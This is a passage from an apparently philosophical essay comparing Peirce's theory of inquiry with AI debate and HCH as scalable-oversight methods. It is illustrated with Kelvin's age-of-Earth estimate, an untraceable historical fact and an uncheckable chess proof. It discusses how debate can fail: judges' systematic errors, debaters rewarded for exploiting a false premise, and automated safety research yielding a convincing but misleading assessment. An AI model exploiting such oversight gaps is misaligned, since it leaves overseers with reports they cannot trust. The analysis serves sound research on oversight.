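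If the debaters accept an invalid argument, they lose the true position for good, and more argument can take them further from it. For example, if each argument has a 2 percent chance of eliminating the truth, the chance that it survives 50 arguments is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent. Handfield and colleagues also found that when debaters care more about truth, they sometimes settle into strategies that leave them with less accurate beliefs. Their model doesn't let anyone restore an eliminated position, which they acknowledge is a simplification. In a real science, someone like Perry can question an old argument.

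### Peirce's inquiry, debate and HCH compared

Bricman and colleagues compare their machine with Descartes's search for a reliable method and Leibniz's plan to settle disagreements by calculation. The comparison in the following table and the three test cases after it are not theirs.

| | Peirce's inquiry | Debate | HCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where new evidence comes from | Observations and experiments, by anyone, at any time | Whatever the debaters can cite or show the judge | Whatever data the person has |
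| Who decides | Nobody in particular | The judge | The person, who combines the copies' answers |
| What is idealised | Time, persistence and a sound method | The debaters' skill and the judge's reliability on simple questions | The number of copies and how exactly they match the person |
| What happens if there is no answer | The question stays open | The judge picks a winner anyway, unless the rules allow "nobody can tell" | A copy guesses, reports that it is stuck, or passes the question on forever |

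The most important difference is in the first row. Peirce relied on experience to correct inquirers, and he rejected the a priori method because it lacks this correction. Legg describes that method as accepting whichever set of beliefs seems most coherent or elegant. A debate without new observations is similar, since the winner is whoever the judge finds more convincing.

*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about AI debate, describes the hope that every answer people rely on will rest on something a person fully understood. That would be better than trusting the AI, but a person can fully understand an argument whose premises are false, as Kelvin did with his own calculation.

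Supporters of debate can reply that debaters can use evidence as well as argument, by citing measurements, running tests and asking for experiments. In the first debate experiment, each move revealed a pixel of a real image. OpenAI reasoned that an image probably contains more pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly support a lie. Similarly, a critic of a program can run it.

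This reply answers much of the objection, but some kinds of observation are easier to include than others. Citing measurements brings in only what people have already observed, and the debaters choose what to cite. Even accurate measurements can support a wrong conclusion, as Kelvin's temperature readings did. Tests work well if they are quick and the judge can see the result. Asking for experiments is closest to what Peirce had in mind, but waiting for the results could slow training. Training may take thousands of debates, and each needs a verdict before the debaters can learn from it. A losing debater would also have a reason to keep asking for one more experiment. One remedy would be to make both debaters predict the result in advance and reward the more accurate one, so that the reward depends partly on the result and not only on the judge's opinion.

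New observations aren't always necessary either. Perry found Kelvin's mistake without any, and mathematicians can settle many questions without observing anything. But geologists needed measurements of lead to find out the Earth's actual age.

Peirce's inquirers can also reopen a question whenever they find something new, whereas a debate ends with the verdict. Buhl and colleagues propose to keep training their system while people use it, which would help if its behaviour changed. But they would keep the same rewards, so any mistake the judge regularly made during training would continue.

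HCH has even less contact with the world. If Hugh asks a copy for the temperature at the bottom of a mine, the copy can look for it in Hugh's data or estimate it, but nobody goes down to measure it.

### A fact that left no trace

Suppose no evidence survives of whether Churchill sneezed an even number of times on a certain day in 1941. The question still has a true answer, but Peirce's inquirers would never settle on "yes" or "no", so on his definition neither answer is true. In HCH, Hugh's copies would search the records and find nothing. If Hugh had to answer yes or no, he would guess, and his guess could be the only fixed point.

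When nobody can tell which answer to a debate question is true, as in Demski's example of Plato's fish, a debater who says so should win if the rules allow that answer. Otherwise, persuasion alone decides the debate.

This case is a serious problem for the proposal by Bricman and colleagues. There is no evidence against either "even" or "odd", so neither seems to face a coherent challenge. Claim A then implies that both are true, which is impossible.

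They could avoid the contradiction by counting "you have no evidence" as a challenge. Both answers, including the true one, would then face an unanswerable challenge, so claim B would fail. Alternatively, they could say that the false answer faces a challenge nobody can find, such as one based on how much dust Churchill breathed in that day. But a search through every possible argument would turn up one coherent story with enough dust for seven sneezes and another with enough for eight. The dust that could have shown which story is true is gone.

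### A false premise that everyone shares

In this case, a claim's survival can mislead people for a long time. Peirce's community has the best chance of recovering because it keeps the question open and its members keep making new observations. Recovery isn't guaranteed, since somebody still has to suspect the premise, and hardly anyone noticed when Perry did. If every copy in HCH is the same person, there is no outsider to suspect it.

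A debater can challenge a shared premise, but has little reason to if the judge is sure of it. Training would instead reward the debaters for using the premise. Theorems about debate don't rule this out, because they treat the human-judgment oracle's answers as correct. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) instead allows for mistakes by the person checking a model's claims, so its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries it out wrongly.

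Separating the judge's opinion from the truth in this way is an improvement, but it is still hard to find out how often people are wrong. Repeating a check helps only if the mistakes are independent, and the same is true of voting among Hugh's copies.

Similarly, Buhl and colleagues expect a judge's random errors to cancel out over training, so they worry mainly about systematic ones. They suggest comparing people's judgements with known answers in subjects like mathematics, although people who judge well there may judge badly elsewhere. They also suggest letting debaters block the kinds of claims that people tend to get wrong. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also warn that human biases can cause systematic errors in such methods.

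Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, expect many such errors in AI safety research, because much of the work has no clear standard of success and people's judgement of it is systematically flawed. They add that debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence. Ten studies based on the same faulty data, for instance, shouldn't count as ten separate reasons.

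Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, looks for rules that would still be safe when people are systematically wrong. One idea is for the debaters to report uncertainty when a question is too different from those people are known to judge reliably. In an analogy Irving has used, people who know only Newton's physics may be unable to follow a debate about relativity, but they may understand an argument that nobody has tested Newton's theory at the speeds involved. The debate would then end without an answer rather than with a confident mistake.

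In Kelvin's case, a debater could have used this approach to argue that nobody had tested whether rock stays rigid for millions of years. That is easier to show than the Earth's true age. But the debater would still have had to think of this objection, and the judge would have had to accept that it mattered.

### A true claim whose only proof is too long to check

There could be a chess position from which White can force a win within 200 moves, but the only proof is a list of winning replies to everything Black might do. The list is far too long for any person or computer to check. All three procedures would reach the right answer in their ideal forms. Peirce's inquirers would eventually finish checking the list. HCH could give each position to a different copy, and every chain of questions would end because the game has a limit. In a debate, Alice could play White and Bob Black. If both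 played perfectly, the judge would only have to watch one game and make sure they followed the rules.

Real debaters make mistakes, so Alice might lose from a winning position. The newer debate rules would not help her much. If she had to write out the whole proof, she would never finish. In prover-estimator debate, her argument would be too sensitive to errors. Whenever Black has 30 possible moves, all 30 must lead to a win for White, so one wrong sub-answer would change the conclusion. According to Buhl and colleagues, this kind of debate gives no answer in such cases, which makes it safe but not useful.

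Mathematical techniques can rewrite a calculation so that a single error would show up in many places. These techniques may not make every long argument robust, because, as Irving points out, the theorem also requires Alice to know the correct answers to the sub-questions. She may know how to play chess well without being able to answer questions about the rewritten version.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on overseeing AI should put learning at its centre. Early work on debate assumed that the AI could already solve the hard problem, but an AI can't defend a winning strategy that it never learned.

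In Kelvin's case a false claim survived, whereas here a true claim fails to win because nobody can present its proof.

### Where survival might be enough

For some subjects, truth may be nothing more than surviving all argument. Comedy was Wright's best candidate, and he thought morality might be another. If morality is one, winning a debate could be part of what makes a moral claim true, and not only evidence that it is true. But the claim would also have to survive every later argument, and one debate can't show that it would.

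*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) suggests what such a debate would reward. Two AI systems argued about whether AI should have rights, and the researchers tracked how strong each claim remained under attack. One system defended panpsychism, the view that consciousness is widespread in nature. Its case depended on integrated information theory, which links consciousness to how a system combines information. When the opponent attacked that theory, three of the first system's main claims fell to a strength of 0.10.

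The opponent, a sceptic, also ended up with a weaker case. Its claim that AI lacks what is necessary for moral rights fell to 0.50, and it withdrew another claim. Its assumption that the discussion was only about current technology stayed at 0.80, and it added narrower claims, such as that legal personhood is different from having moral rights. Claims with the least content tended to survive best. Perhaps neither "AI should have rights" nor its opposite would survive every objection, in which case the question would have no true answer on this view of morality. The debate also depended largely on a theory of consciousness, whose truth doesn't obviously depend on how well anyone can defend it.

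In moral debates, the debaters may know the answer no better than the judge does. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), which tests debate on such subjective questions, notes that a debater who sincerely believes a wrong answer may argue for it as well as an opponent argues for the right one. It also reports that models were more persuasive when they defended what they already believed. If both debaters start with the same belief, the result may reflect that belief more than the quality of the arguments.

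Which claims survive could also depend on the order of the arguments. The researcher Wei Dai worries that people accept bad philosophical arguments and are then hard to talk out of them. Two groups could hear the same arguments in different orders and settle on opposite moral views. Someone who thinks moral truth is just whatever survives all argument would have to say that each view is true for its own group, or that neither survived in the right way.

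*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) suggests a more modest aim. It proposes AI assistants that help people examine their opinions by asking questions, until those opinions hold up under the questions that matter, a state called "erotetic equilibrium". Two people can reach this state and still disagree. This seems a sensible aim for matters of taste, on which people can disagree without anyone being wrong.

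Some writers apply similar ideas to truth in general. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) argues that for language models we should adopt a consensus theory, on which truth depends on what a community of language users accepts and commits itself to. It draws on Peirce's complaint that truth becomes "a useless word" if it means correspondence with reality. But Peirce didn't think a community's present agreement could make a claim true. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) rejects both correspondence with reality and coherence at the end of an ideal conversation, and asks instead whether a belief is useful for some purpose. That may be a good way to decide whether to treat an AI as a legal person. It is less helpful for engineers who want to know if a bridge will hold, because whether their belief is useful depends on whether the bridge does hold.

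For factual questions, researchers can measure how reliable agreement is as evidence of truth. *Physics of Agents* (2026) reports that groups of AI agents tended to move towards the correct answer as they exchanged messages, and switched from wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse. The subjective questions had no correct answer to compare the agents' answers with.

Whether an AI system is safe to use is partly a moral question, since people have to decide how much risk to accept, but what the system will do is a factual question. Bowkis and colleagues warn that automated research could produce a compelling but badly misleading safety assessment even if no AI intended to deceive anyone. Such an assessment might survive every objection its reviewers could think of even though the system was dangerous.
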